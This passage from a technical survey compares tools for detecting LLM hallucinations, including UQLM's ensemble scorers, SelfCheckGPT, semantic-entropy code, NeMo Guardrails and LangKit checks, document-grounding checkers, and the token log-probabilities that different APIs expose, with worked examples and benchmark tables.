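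For an example with invented constants, let $\alpha$ be 0.75 and $\beta$ 0.8. The weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the Sibelius example, two of the five samples matched the original exactly, so $E$ is 0.4. If the NLI model finds a certain contradiction with "Eight" and none with the other four samples, $N$ is 0.8. If the model judges its own answer correct, $J$ is 1, and the ensemble score is

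$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.76.$$

A judgement of "uncertain" would lower it to 0.66, and "incorrect" to 0.56.

Exact match works poorly for answers longer than a few words, because two sampled paragraphs almost never agree letter for letter. $E$ is then nearly always 0, and with these weights even a perfectly consistent answer cannot score above 0.8. The ranking of the answers barely changes, but a threshold chosen on short answers would reject too many long ones.

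With five samples, the default ensemble calls the language model seven times per question: once for the original response, five times for the samples and once for the judgement. The NLI model also compares each sample with the original in both directions, which makes ten comparisons.

### Tuning the weights

A user with some known answers can replace the default weights. The `tune` method takes a list of prompts and an answer key, generates and scores a response to each prompt, and uses a grader to mark each response correct or incorrect. An optimiser then searches for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and give the best result on the marked responses. Later calls to `generate_and_score` use the new weights.

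Bouchard and Chauhan describe two ways to choose the weights. The first maximises AUROC, which needs no threshold, and sets a threshold afterwards. The second chooses the weights and threshold together to maximise a measure that depends on both, such as the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted). Tuning for F1 makes sense when the application will accept or block each answer, while AUROC suits applications where people review the lowest-scoring answers first.

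Four invented answers show how a combination can beat both of its parts:

| Answer | Consistency | Judge | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B, right | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| C, wrong | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| D, wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Consistency alone has an AUROC of 0.75, because it ranks C above B. The judge alone has 0.875, because it gives A and D the same score. Averaging the two with equal weights ranks both right answers above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. The improvement depends on the scorers making different mistakes. If the judge had also scored C too high, averaging would have helped less.

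The example also shows why a small answer key is risky. Any judge weight above about 0.29 and below 1 gives the same perfect AUROC on the four answers, so the optimiser has no basis for choosing among these weights. On new questions, they could perform very differently.

### The 2025 experiments

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the scorers on four language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.0-Pro and Gemini-1.5-Flash. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain mathematical word problems, CSQA and AI2-ARC are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, and PopQA and NQ-Open ask factual questions with free-text answers. For each question, they generated an original response and 15 samples at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash served as judges. They could not compute token-probability scores for GPT-3.5 because their access to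 that model did not include token probabilities.

The table shows the best AUROC for each of the 24 combinations of four models and six datasets, as reported in the August 2025 version of the paper, with the scorer named wherever the tuned ensemble did not come first. To test the ensemble on answers that had not influenced its weights, Bouchard and Chauhan divided each set of 1,000 answers into five parts, tuned on four, tested on the fifth and repeated this for every part.

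| Dataset | Gemini-1.0-Pro | Gemini-1.5-Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| PopQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72, cosine similarity | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SVAMP | 0.88, semantic entropy | 0.89, minimum token probability | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CSQA | 0.87, GPT-4o as judge | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.90 | 0.93, length-normalised probability | 0.91 | 0.86, length-normalised probability |

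The ensemble beat all its components on AUROC in 18 of the 24 combinations and on F1 in 16. Bouchard and Chauhan give the same two counts in a NeurIPS conference abstract. The paper's final version, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted, is their November 2025 revision.

No single scorer came close to that record. Excluding the ensemble, the best scorer was a text-comparison method in 11 combinations, a judge in 8 and a token-probability method in 5. Bouchard and Chauhan write in their introduction that text-comparison and token-probability methods consistently outperform judges, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. But the comparison is slightly uneven because there were three judges and only two token-probability scorers, and the token-probability scorers had no scores for GPT-3.5.

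Among the methods that compare texts, the two that use an NLI model (semantic entropy and non-contradiction) ranked first in 18 combinations. This supports BSDetector's use of non-contradiction. The two token-probability scorers performed almost identically in most cases. The study predates the larger selection of methods in version 0.4.0, so it does not cover P(True), CoCoA or semantic density.

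The ranking of the methods could reverse completely depending on the dataset and model. On AI2-ARC with Gemini-1.5-Flash, length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.93, while the text-comparison methods scored between 0.46 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. The model gave practically the same answer every time, right or wrong, so comparing the samples gave no information about correctness. Semantic entropy was therefore useless as a detector in this case, despite its good average.

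The judges' performance varied just as much. GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance at judging GSM8K answers from all four models. GPT-4o was the best judge in 19 combinations, and it also answered more questions correctly than the other three models on every dataset. Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that a model's accuracy on a dataset is a guide to how well it can judge answers to the same questions. It is therefore plausible that a model is likely to be worst at judging its own answers on the questions where it makes most of its mistakes, though the evidence comes from only three judges. Cost is one possible reason to use GPT-4o only as a judge and let a weaker model write the answers, since a judge only has to return a number.

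High F1 scores in the study need careful reading because Bouchard and Chauhan count correct answers as the positive class. The best scorer for Gemini-1.0-Pro on AI2-ARC had an F1 of 0.97, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1.00. A rule that accepted every answer would get the same F1 if 95% of the answers were right. The ensemble was the best scorer for GPT-3.5 on PopQA, but its precision was only 0.32, so about two thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong.

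Keeping only the answers that scored at least 0.6 raised accuracy. Gemini-1.0-Pro answered 15% of the PopQA questions correctly, but 69% of the answers that met this threshold with the best text-comparison method were correct. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, the same threshold on a token-probability score raised accuracy from 55% to 81%. The initial 55% is low for GPT-4o on school mathematics, probably because the prompts did not let it write out its working. A model that reasons step by step might produce quite different scores.

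### How far the ensemble results can be trusted

Bouchard and Chauhan, who help develop UQLM, ran this comparison on their own ensemble with their own package. The ensemble was trained on 800 labeled answers in each round, while the single scorers used none. A tougher test would compare the ensemble with another method that learns from labels, such as LARS. On the other hand, they compared it with whichever single scorer did best in each combination, a choice no user could make in advance. The ensemble would have won more often against one fixed scorer.

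Three of the package's developers have since tested ensembles on newer models and harder tasks in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026). They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nine datasets that included short answers, long texts and code. They compared the weighted average with three classifiers that take the same scores as input: logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 30 of 32 settings, tied in one and was 0.01 lower in the other.

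Many of the gains were modest. On code, for example, the ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.84 to 0.85 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Chauhan and colleagues note that they chose the best single scorer using the test results, which made it harder to beat. But their headline count also uses the best of four ensembles in each setting, which gives the ensembles a similar advantage.

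UQLM combines scores with a weighted average, which was not always the best method. On OpenR1-Math, a set of math problems, it levelled off at an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.86, while random forests reached 0.90 with both Gemini models. A weighted average gives a high judge rating the same weight whether or not the samples agree, but a random forest can learn that the rating matters only in some cases. Chauhan and colleagues consider logistic regression the best compromise between performance and stability. The package page for version 0.6.8 describes only weighted averaging, so a user who wants logistic regression can export the scores as a table and fit the regression with a separate library.

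The weighted average often stopped improving after tuning on 100 to 200 labeled answers and logistic regression after 200 to 300, while random forests and boosted trees kept improving with more. A team that can check a few hundred answers by hand could therefore realistically use an ensemble.

The labels can come from a different dataset in the same field. When Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on another, such as a second collection of mathematical problems, the ensembles still beat the best single scorer in 23 of 28 settings. Ensembles made only of sampling-based scorers that compare texts were nearly as good as the full ones, which is useful for models that return no token probabilities. Combining only the token-probability scores of a single answer, which are quick to compute, brought little benefit.

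Chauhan and colleagues cite some support from outside CVS Health. A 2025 study led by Yavuz Bakman, one of TruthTorchLM's developers, also found that ensembles consistently beat the best single method, even with little training data.

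## Narrower tools: SelfCheckGPT, research code and document checkers

Some methods in the large libraries began as small programs, several of which are still available. Companies have also built one or two consistency checks into packages that mostly do other things. Other tools, which their developers also call hallucination detectors, compare an answer with a document rather than measure the model's uncertainty.

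### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, a Python package by Potsawee Manakul, gives each sentence of a text an uncertainty score. The user supplies the text, already split into sentences, and several sampled responses to the same prompt. A sentence's score is high when the samples do not support it. The package does not need token probabilities.

SelfCheckGPT's five variants differ in how they compare a sentence with the samples. Context7's *SelfCheckGPT*, documentation that a website generated from the code repository, shows the output of all five for the same text and three samples. The text's first sentence gives the birth date, nationality and profession of the radio host Michael Alan Weiner, and the second names his show, *The Savage Nation*.

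| Variant | What the score measures | Range | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 1 minus the similarity to the closest sentence in each sample, averaged | 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| MQAG | how far the answers to multiple-choice questions change when a model reads the samples instead of the text | 0 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| N-gram (single words) | how rare the sentence's words are in the text and samples | 0 upwards | 3.18 | 3.28 |
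| NLI | probability that a sample contradicts the sentence, averaged | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| LLM prompt | share of samples that, according to a language model, do not support the sentence | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All five variants give the second sentence the higher score, but they differ in what they would flag at a threshold of 0.5. The NLI and prompt variants would flag only the second sentence, BERTScore and MQAG would flag neither, and the n-gram variant would flag both. The threshold therefore has to be chosen separately for each variant.

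The second sentence is also true, since Weiner, who broadcasts as Michael Savage, hosted *The Savage Nation*. The samples, apparently written for the demonstration, either call the show "The Savage Country" or leave it out. The NLI score of 0.98 accurately reflects these samples, but it is a false alarm.

The prompt variant makes one model call for every pair of sentence and sample, so a text of 20 sentences with five samples takes 100 calls. The NLI variant makes the same comparisons with a small local model, and Context7 recommends it as the best compromise between accuracy and speed. The prompt variant with GPT-3.5-turbo did best on the package's test set, 238 short biographies that GPT-3 wrote and people checked sentence by sentence. Its area under the precision-recall curve for finding inaccurate sentences was 93.42 out of 100, according to SourcePulse's *selfcheckgpt*, a summary of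 the repository. Random scores would already get about 73, because about 73% of the sentences contain an error.

Scores from the BERTScore variant before version 0.1.4 are not comparable with later ones. That version added rescaling of the similarities and turned it on by default, according to the changelog on Safety CLI, a software security site.

Development of SelfCheckGPT seems to have stopped. The last release on PyPI dates from 10 March 2024, and version 0.1.7 was still the newest listed on pepy.tech's *selfcheckgpt* page in October 2026. The page showed 628 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones. According to SourcePulse in January 2026, the repository had last changed about a year earlier.

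### The Oxford code for semantic entropy

The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML) published code with both of its papers on semantic entropy. The code consists of scripts for repeating the experiments and isn't meant for use inside an application. The user chooses a model and a set of questions. The scripts then generate answers, save their probabilities and hidden states, compute uncertainty scores and measure how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones.

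Only the newer repository is worth using. Its developers describe the older one as deprecated in their README, *semantic uncertainty*. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives a stronger reason: bugs in token handling had made the results of the group's first paper much worse than they should have been. The group also changed how the calculation weights the sampled answers. Programs based on the older and newer code can therefore give different numbers, even though both results are called semantic entropy.

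The newer code needs a lot of GPU memory. SourcePulse's *semantic_uncertainty* lists one GPU with 24 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters and two with 80 GB each for one with 70 billion. A trial run on TriviaQA with the smallest Llama 2 chat model takes about an hour. The scripts support Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, so testing a model from 2026 will probably require adapting them. As of May 2026, the code had not changed for about a year.

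### What small code bases lack and what they offer

Bouchard and colleagues present UQLM partly as a remedy for such gaps. They call SelfCheckGPT's set of techniques narrow and say it doesn't combine scoring with generation, which they see as a barrier for practitioners outside specialised research. Both descriptions are accurate, since SelfCheckGPT has no ensembles, no tuning and no scorers based on token probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and users have to write the code that collects the samples.

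The lack of generation matters less to someone who already has saved samples. Working from saved samples is not an advantage over UQLM, though, because UQLM's `score` method accepts them too.

SelfCheckGPT's code is short enough for one person to read in full. The source archive of version 0.1.7 on PyPI's *SelfCheckGPT* page is only 16.7 kB. A researcher can find every default, see what each score measures and copy a single variant into another project. Because the package is no longer updated, its scores are also unlikely to change as `sequence_probability` did in UQLM 0.5.0. But PyTorch and the other libraries it depends on keep changing, so the code may stop running unless the user keeps old versions of them too.

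A developer can use the Oxford scripts as a reference by running them and a newer library on the same saved answers and comparing the semantic entropy each computes. Since the answers are identical, any difference must come from the scoring.

### Consistency checks in NeMo Guardrails and LangKit

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a library for controlling what a chatbot may say. One of its checks is a simplified form of SelfCheckGPT. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the check generates two extra responses and prompts the language model for a yes-or-no answer on whether the original agrees with them. Depending on the settings, the chatbot withholds a doubtful answer or shows it with a warning.

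The function returns True if it detects a hallucination and False if it doesn't, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.hallucination.actions*. It doesn't return a score, so users can't make the check stricter by moving a threshold or send the most doubtful answers to a reviewer first.

Two samples are also very few. The example prompt has no rule for mixed responses, so if the original answer to the Sibelius question is "Seven" and the extra responses are "Seven" and "Eight", the result depends on how the model interprets the instruction. The library raises an error if users don't define this prompt themselves, so the same check may apply different criteria in different chatbots.

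NVIDIA still maintains the library, and Gitpedia's *NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails Library* dates version 0.22.0 to 22 May 2026. The default of two extra responses also appears in NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.21.0.

Mintlify's *hallucination detection*, third-party documentation for the library, recommends this check for general knowledge questions and a document check for answers based on retrieved text. It also recommends the sample check for creative or opinion-based answers, which is poor advice because good answers of that kind differ from one sample to the next.

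LangKit, from the monitoring company WhyLabs, records properties of prompts and responses, such as readability and toxicity, so that a company can track them over time. Its `response_hallucination` feature compares a response with additional samples. A contributor explained in a GitHub request for changes that the feature combines text similarity with a language model's judgement, and that neither part works until the user has set up a language model. Another GitHub request concerned using the same model to generate and judge the samples.

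The consistency check for hallucinations is easy to miss. A copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms lists it, but the package's description on PyPI and WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Modules* don't mention it. *LLM Monitoring Modules* does include a score for how relevant a response is to its prompt, but that is no substitute, because a wrong answer such as "Sibelius composed eight symphonies" is still highly relevant to the question.

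LangKit is a risky choice for a new project. Its newest version on PyPI in November 2026 was still 0.0.35, which DepScope's *langkit* dates to November 2024. Apple acquired LangKit's developer, WhyLabs, in January 2025, according to the trade blog AppSecSanta. The same month, WhyLabs released its monitoring platform as open source and announced that it would take no feature requests or outside contributions. The announcement doesn't mention LangKit, but the lack of newer releases suggests that WhyLabs has stopped working on it too.

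### Checkers that need a document

A document checker estimates whether a source text supports an answer. Some use a small trained model, as MiniCheck does in TruthTorchLM, while others prompt a general language model.

NeMo Guardrails offers both kinds. Its basic check gives a language model the retrieved passages and the answer, and requires a yes or no. The function returns a number from 0 to 1, and the chatbot refuses to respond if the number is below 0.5. NVIDIA explains that the function returns a number only to match its other checkers, so the number isn't a finely graded confidence score. The alternatives are AlignScore, which uses a version of RoBERTa and has to run on a separate server, and Lynx, a Patronus AI model available with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

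The basic check can fail for reasons unrelated to the document. If the language model reaches its token limit before it gives a verdict, the score is 0 and the chatbot blocks the answer. NVIDIA notes that this typically happens with reasoning models, which use tokens to work through the problem first. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, so a team that switches to a reasoning model could find many good answers blocked.

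Guardrails AI, a separate project despite the similar name, lets users install individual checks from a shared collection. Guardrails AI's *grounded ai hallucination* (2024) describes one that uses a fine-tuned language model to decide whether the supplied context supports a response. The check's developer, GroundedAI, dated it October 2024 and licensed it under Apache 2.

Bouchard and colleagues put Ragas, DeepEval and RefChecker in the same group. Ragas calculates what it calls faithfulness by splitting an answer into claims and checking each one against the retrieved text:

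$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of claims that the text supports}}{\text{number of claims in the answer}}.$$

DeepEval has a similar measure. RefChecker breaks an answer into statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and labels each one as supported, contradicted or neither.

RefChecker's third label separates claims that the document doesn't address from claims that it contradicts, a distinction lost when a tool reports only the share of supported claims. Suppose the answer is "Sibelius composed seven symphonies and finished the last in 1924", and the document gives the number but no dates. Both claims are true, yet faithfulness is only 0.5, the same as if the document had contradicted the date. That score is right for a company that must not go beyond its own manuals, but too low as an estimate of whether the answer is true.

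These tools can't check a response without a document. The hallucination check from Arthur, another monitoring company, returns "Skipped" if the context is missing or if the context and response together are too long. An application that treats every result except a failure as a pass would accept these responses unchecked.

### Agreement with a document and agreement among samples

Let $y$ be an answer to a question and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ further answers that the same model gives to the same prompt. If $s$ is a measure of agreement between 0 and 1, the average agreement with the samples is

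$$A(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(y, y_k).$$

For a document $d$, the corresponding quantity is $D(y, d)$, the probability that $d$ supports $y$ according to a checker. $A$ depends on the other answers the model tends to give, while $D$ depends on the document's text. If the document isn't in the prompt, neither value determines the other.

A model that always gives the wrong answer "Eight" to the Sibelius question has an $A$ of 1. If the document is an encyclopedia article that lists seven symphonies, a good checker gives a $D$ near 0. The answer then passes the sample test but fails the document test. OATML lists learned errors like this one among the errors that semantic entropy misses.

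Conversely, a correct answer can have a low $A$ and a high $D$. A model that is guessing might output "Seven" first and then "Eight", "Six", "Seven", "Nine" and "Eight". Only one of the five samples matches, so $A$ is 0.2, but the encyclopedia supports the answer, so $D$ is near 1. The low $A$ is useful because it shows that the model was right by luck and may well get a similar question wrong.

Applications that retrieve documents usually put them in the prompt, which makes the two quantities dependent. If the retrieved page misprints the number as eight, the model may copy it into the original response and every sample. $A$ and $D$ are then both close to 1 even though the answer is wrong. High agreement among the samples adds little evidence here because they all rely on the same page. Disagreement is more informative, since it can mean that the page is ambiguous or doesn't contain the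 answer and that the model is guessing.

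## What API-only and open-weight models allow

A language model computes activations, attention weights and a probability for every possible next token, but the software connecting it to a toolkit may pass on only the generated text. The scoring methods a toolkit can use therefore depend on that software as well as on whether the model's weights are public.

### Connections through Hugging Face, LiteLLM and LangChain

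TruthTorchLM runs a Hugging Face model in the same program as the scoring methods, so a method can read anything the model computes. If the user gives the name of an API-only model instead, TruthTorchLM sends the request through LiteLLM, and the methods get only what the provider returns.

UQLM uses LangChain to access API-only models and local models served through Ollama. LangChain connects to each service through a separate piece of code called a wrapper. Bouchard and colleagues note that some wrappers do not pass on log-probabilities. UQLM's token-based scorers therefore need a provider that returns log-probabilities and a wrapper that passes them on.

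| Information | Hugging Face, local model | LiteLLM or LangChain | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | yes | yes | all |
| Probability of each chosen token | yes | depends on the provider and, in LangChain, the wrapper | LARS, MARS, PTrue, SAR and SemanticEntropy in TruthTorchLM; most of WhiteBoxUQ in UQLM |
| Probabilities of other likely tokens | yes, for the whole vocabulary | a limited number, if any | top-K negentropy and probability margin in UQLM |
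| Activations and attention weights | yes | no | INSIDE, SAPLMA and AttentionScore in TruthTorchLM |

Yaldiz and colleagues classify 18 methods, of which 15 work without internal states and 10 work without internal states or token probabilities. In their experiments, INSIDE, SAPLMA and AttentionScore have no results for GPT-4o-mini because they need internal states. All five grey-box methods, which need token probabilities but not internal states, have scores because OpenAI returned token probabilities for that model.

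UQLM has no scorers that read internal states, so running a local model gives users no extra methods. It may even give them fewer than some APIs do, if the wrapper doesn't return the log-probabilities. The package page for version 0.6.8 uses Ollama only in the example for judges, which need only text. To use the activations of an open-weight model, users need TruthTorchLM or LM-Polygraph.

Losing token probabilities did not necessarily mean worse detection in the tests by Yaldiz and colleagues. Among methods that need no labelled answers, the best text-only method matched or beat the best grey-box method on all three datasets with GPT-4o-mini:

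| Dataset | Best text-only method | Best grey-box method without labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | VerbalizedConfidence, 0.836 | SAR, 0.835 |
| GSM8K | MultiLLMCollab, 0.933 | PTrue, 0.833 |
| FactScore-Bio | VerbalizedConfidence, 0.717 | SemanticEntropy, 0.681 |

The comparison favours the text-only group, which had eight candidates on TriviaQA, while the other group had four. The winners were also picked separately for each dataset after the results were known, which a user could not do in advance. The clearer advantage of token probabilities is that they come with the original response, whereas UQLM's text comparisons require five more model calls by default.

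### Scoring one answer from its tokens

The simplest token-based scores need one number per token, the probability of the token that the model chose. CVS Health's *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, an example notebook for UQLM, defines three of them. For an answer of $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$, they are

$$\text{sequence probability} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_L,$$

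$$\text{length-normalised probability} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_L)^{1/L},$$

$$\text{minimum token probability} = \min(p_1, \dots, p_L).$$

Suppose a model answers the Sibelius question with "He composed seven", that each word is one token, and that the token probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The sequence probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.432$. The length-normalised probability is the cube root of that, 0.756, and the minimum token probability is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the answer passes on length-normalised probability and fails on the other two scores.

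If the model had added three more tokens that were practically certain, the sequence probability and the minimum would stay the same, but the length-normalised probability would rise to 0.87. Padding an answer with such tokens therefore raises its length-normalised probability without making the model any surer of the number.

CVS Health's notebook shows this effect. In it, GPT-4.1 answers 200 GSM8K problems with instructions to return only the result. It answered "$20" to one problem where the right answer was 5, and "24" to another where the right answer was 42. In "$20", the dollar sign was almost certain and the number after it had a probability of 0.59, which gives a length-normalised probability of 0.77. The answer "24" was a single token with a probability of 0.74. The dollar sign therefore raised the length-normalised score of "$20" above that of "24", while the minimum token probability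 ranks "$20" well below.

The minimum token probability may be low because of a choice of wording that has nothing to do with the facts, such as "He" where the model could equally have written "Sibelius". Longer answers contain more such choices, so the minimum tends to fall with length too.

CVS Health set a threshold for each score on the first 100 answers and tested it on the other 100. The two scores performed almost the same, with an F1 of 0.765 for the minimum probability and 0.768 for the length-normalised probability. Accepting every answer would have given about 0.66.

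### Using the alternatives to each token

Some APIs also return the probabilities of the other tokens the model was likely to choose. If $p_{jk}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token at position $j$, the top-K entropy at that position is

$$H_K(j) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{jk} \log p_{jk}.$$

It is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ tokens are equally likely. UQLM converts it into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

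$$N_K(j) = 1 - \frac{H_K(j)}{\log K}.$$

The notebook has a plus sign where this formula has a minus. That must be a misprint, because a plus would give every uncertain token a score above 1, and the scores in the same notebook are all below 1. UQLM reports either the average or the minimum of $N_K(j)$ over the answer.

Because $K$ is part of the score's definition, two users who run this scorer on the same answer with different limits will get different numbers. $K$ defaults to 15, according to CVS Health's *uqlm.scorers.white_box.WhiteBoxUQ*, a reference page for version 0.5.4 or later. The token "24" in the example had a probability of 0.74, its closest rival had 0.24, and the score was 0.75. With $K = 5$, the same token would score about 0.6, because $\log 5$ is much smaller than $\log 15$.

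A limited list also omits part of the distribution. In a self-published test, Robert Sneiderman ran four models with vLLM, a program for serving open-weight models, which let him request far more alternatives than commercial APIs offer. For multiple-choice questions, five alternatives gave the same calibration error as about 99,000. In open-ended text, a list of 20 left out more than 1% of the probability at about one token in five. This is one informal experiment, but the difference is to be expected because open-ended text has many acceptable next words.

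Like top-K entropy, the probability margin (the average gap in probability between the two most likely tokens) doesn't depend on which token the model actually chose. At a temperature of 1, a model sometimes picks an unlikely token, and Google Cloud's reference documentation warns that the chosen token may not be among the top candidates. If "seven" has a probability of 0.95 and "eight" has 0.03, and the model picks "eight", the margin for that token is 0.92, which looks confident, but the minimum token probability is 0.03. For answers generated with randomness, it is safer to use the margin alongside a score based on the chosen tokens.

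The average top-K score had the highest F1 of the five scorers, 0.793, on the 100 test answers in CVS Health's notebook. Its lead over 0.768 is too small to justify choosing a provider for its longer list of alternative tokens.

### P(True)

The scores above come from the tokens of the original response, whereas P(True) needs a second call, with a prompt that contains the question $x$ and the answer $y$:

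$$\text{P(True)} = P(\text{"True"} \mid x, y, \text{request for a verdict}).$$

A binary judge returns only 0 or 1, so it would approve two answers equally even if the model gave "True" a probability of 0.55 for one and 0.98 for the other. P(True) uses the probability itself, so it ranks the second answer higher.

When the model writes "False", the API reports the probability of "False", say 0.7, and "True" may appear only among the alternatives. A program without the alternatives can estimate the probability of "True" as $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, but this counts every other possible word as "True".

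P(True) depends heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. In tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.833 on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, third among the 12 methods tested, but only 0.654 with LLaMA-3-8B. Even with GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC of 0.772 on TriviaQA was the second-lowest of 13 methods. One possible explanation is that a model can find a mistake in a calculation by working through it again, but rechecking doesn't help when it can't recall a fact.

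### Which APIs return log-probabilities

OpenAI's *using logprobs* explains that the API's `logprobs` setting returns the log-probability of each output token and `top_logprobs` adds the most likely alternatives. LiteLLM's completion function accepts settings with the same names. According to LangChain's *How to get log probabilities*, only certain LangChain chat models can return log-probabilities, and users of OpenAI models have to switch `logprobs` on. The values then appear in the message's `response_metadata`. UQLM's examples never switch the setting on explicitly, so the library evidently does this itself.

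OpenAI's guide limits the alternatives to five per token, but UQLM requests 15. The guide is probably out of date on this limit, because Sneiderman gives 20 as the standard, and the score of 0.75 for "24", which came from GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure service, is impossible with only five alternatives.

Google's support for log-probabilities has changed more. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced them on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for models, with 1 to 20 alternatives per token. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, on either Vertex AI or AI Studio. Someone who appears to be on Google's support staff replied that this is intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

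| Model | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on Azure | yes | scores in CVS Health's notebook |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | J_Kvt's report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | J_Kvt's report and the forum's reply |

This affects UQLM, whose package page for version 0.6.8 demonstrates the token-based scorers with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who switches to a Gemini 3.X model will get no token probabilities, but the seven text-comparison scorers, the judges and the default ensemble will still work.

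Support for log-probabilities was unreliable even before the 3.X models. In another forum thread, *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer describes almost a year in which the feature worked at times, then only on Vertex AI, then on both of Google's interfaces, and then stopped again. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash through the standard Gemini API fails with an error message that the model does not support them. Anyone who plans to rely on a grey-box method should first send a short request to the exact model and interface they will use, and have a text-only method ready as a replacement.

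WhiteBoxUQ's `score` method works on saved answers, but it requires their original log-probabilities. With an open-weight model, teams can recompute these by processing the saved text again. Chat APIs generally return log-probabilities only for text they have just generated, so teams that use them need to save the log-probabilities with the answers they plan to score later.

### Reasoning models

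Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash can both reason before answering, so reasoning does not in itself prevent a provider from returning log-probabilities, though it does change what the log-probabilities measure.

Let $r$ be the reasoning that the model writes before its answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The token probabilities of the answer give $P(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer once the model has finished that particular piece of reasoning. The probability of the answer to the prompt alone is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

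$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r).$$

Suppose the model's reasoning concludes "seven" in 60% of runs and "eight" in the other 40%, and the model then copies that conclusion into its answer with a probability of 0.99. Every answer gets a token-based score of 0.99, including the wrong ones. Sampling both the reasoning and the answer several times would show the disagreement, since about 60% of the answers would be expected to be "seven".

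CVS Health's GSM8K notebook avoids this problem by telling GPT-4.1 to return only the result, but the model's accuracy was then just 49.5%. Letting the model reason may produce many more right answers but make the token scores much less useful. When a model reasons before answering, text comparisons are worth their extra cost even if log-probabilities are available.

### Names that changed or mislead

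In January 2026, UQLM 0.5.0 replaced `normalized_probability` with a length-normalised `sequence_probability`. CVS Health had announced the change about two months earlier in its notes for version 0.4.0.

Code that requests `normalized_probability` or reads a column of that name from the results needs editing. Code that already used `sequence_probability` is at greater risk because it still runs but can return different scores. For "He composed seven", the score would rise from 0.432 to 0.756 with no change in the model or the answer, and a threshold of 0.5 would now accept the answer.

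Setting `length_normalize` to false restores the raw product for this scorer, but in WhiteBoxUQ the setting also applies to semantic entropy, semantic density, Monte Carlo sequence probability and CoCoA. Getting the raw product alongside a length-normalised CoCoA score therefore requires two scorer objects.

UQLM uses the name `semantic_negentropy` for both the text-only version of semantic entropy in BlackBoxUQ and the grey-box version in WhiteBoxUQ, so a results table also has to include the class. TruthTorchLM's published table lists only a grey-box version.

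CVS Health's *White-Box Scorers* lists access to internal model states as an advantage of UQLM's white-box scorers, although they use only token probabilities. The documentation is also inconsistent about the name of one scorer. The WhiteBoxUQ reference page calls it `max_token_negentropy`, while the notebook and release notes call it `min_token_negentropy`. The second name matches the calculation, because UQLM reports the lowest token negentropy, which belongs to the token with the highest entropy.

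### Errors in reading log-probabilities

Providers return log-probabilities in different formats. The OpenAI data in CVS Health's notebook is a list with one entry per token, each with a `logprob` field. Gemini's response, printed by a user in *Get logprobs at output token level*, has the values under `chosen_candidates` in a `log_probability` field. A toolkit needs separate code for each format, and a mistake in that code affects every grey-box score for the models that use it.

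UQLM has had several bugs in how it retrieves log-probabilities. Version 0.4.5, released in December 2025, fixed how the library checks the model's name during retrieval. Version 0.5.10, released in April 2026, fixed log-probability extraction for Llama models and some unusual cases in the handling of top-K alternatives. CVS Health does not say whether the bugs caused wrong scores or no scores, so token-based results for Llama models from earlier versions are worth rerunning before comparing them with new ones.

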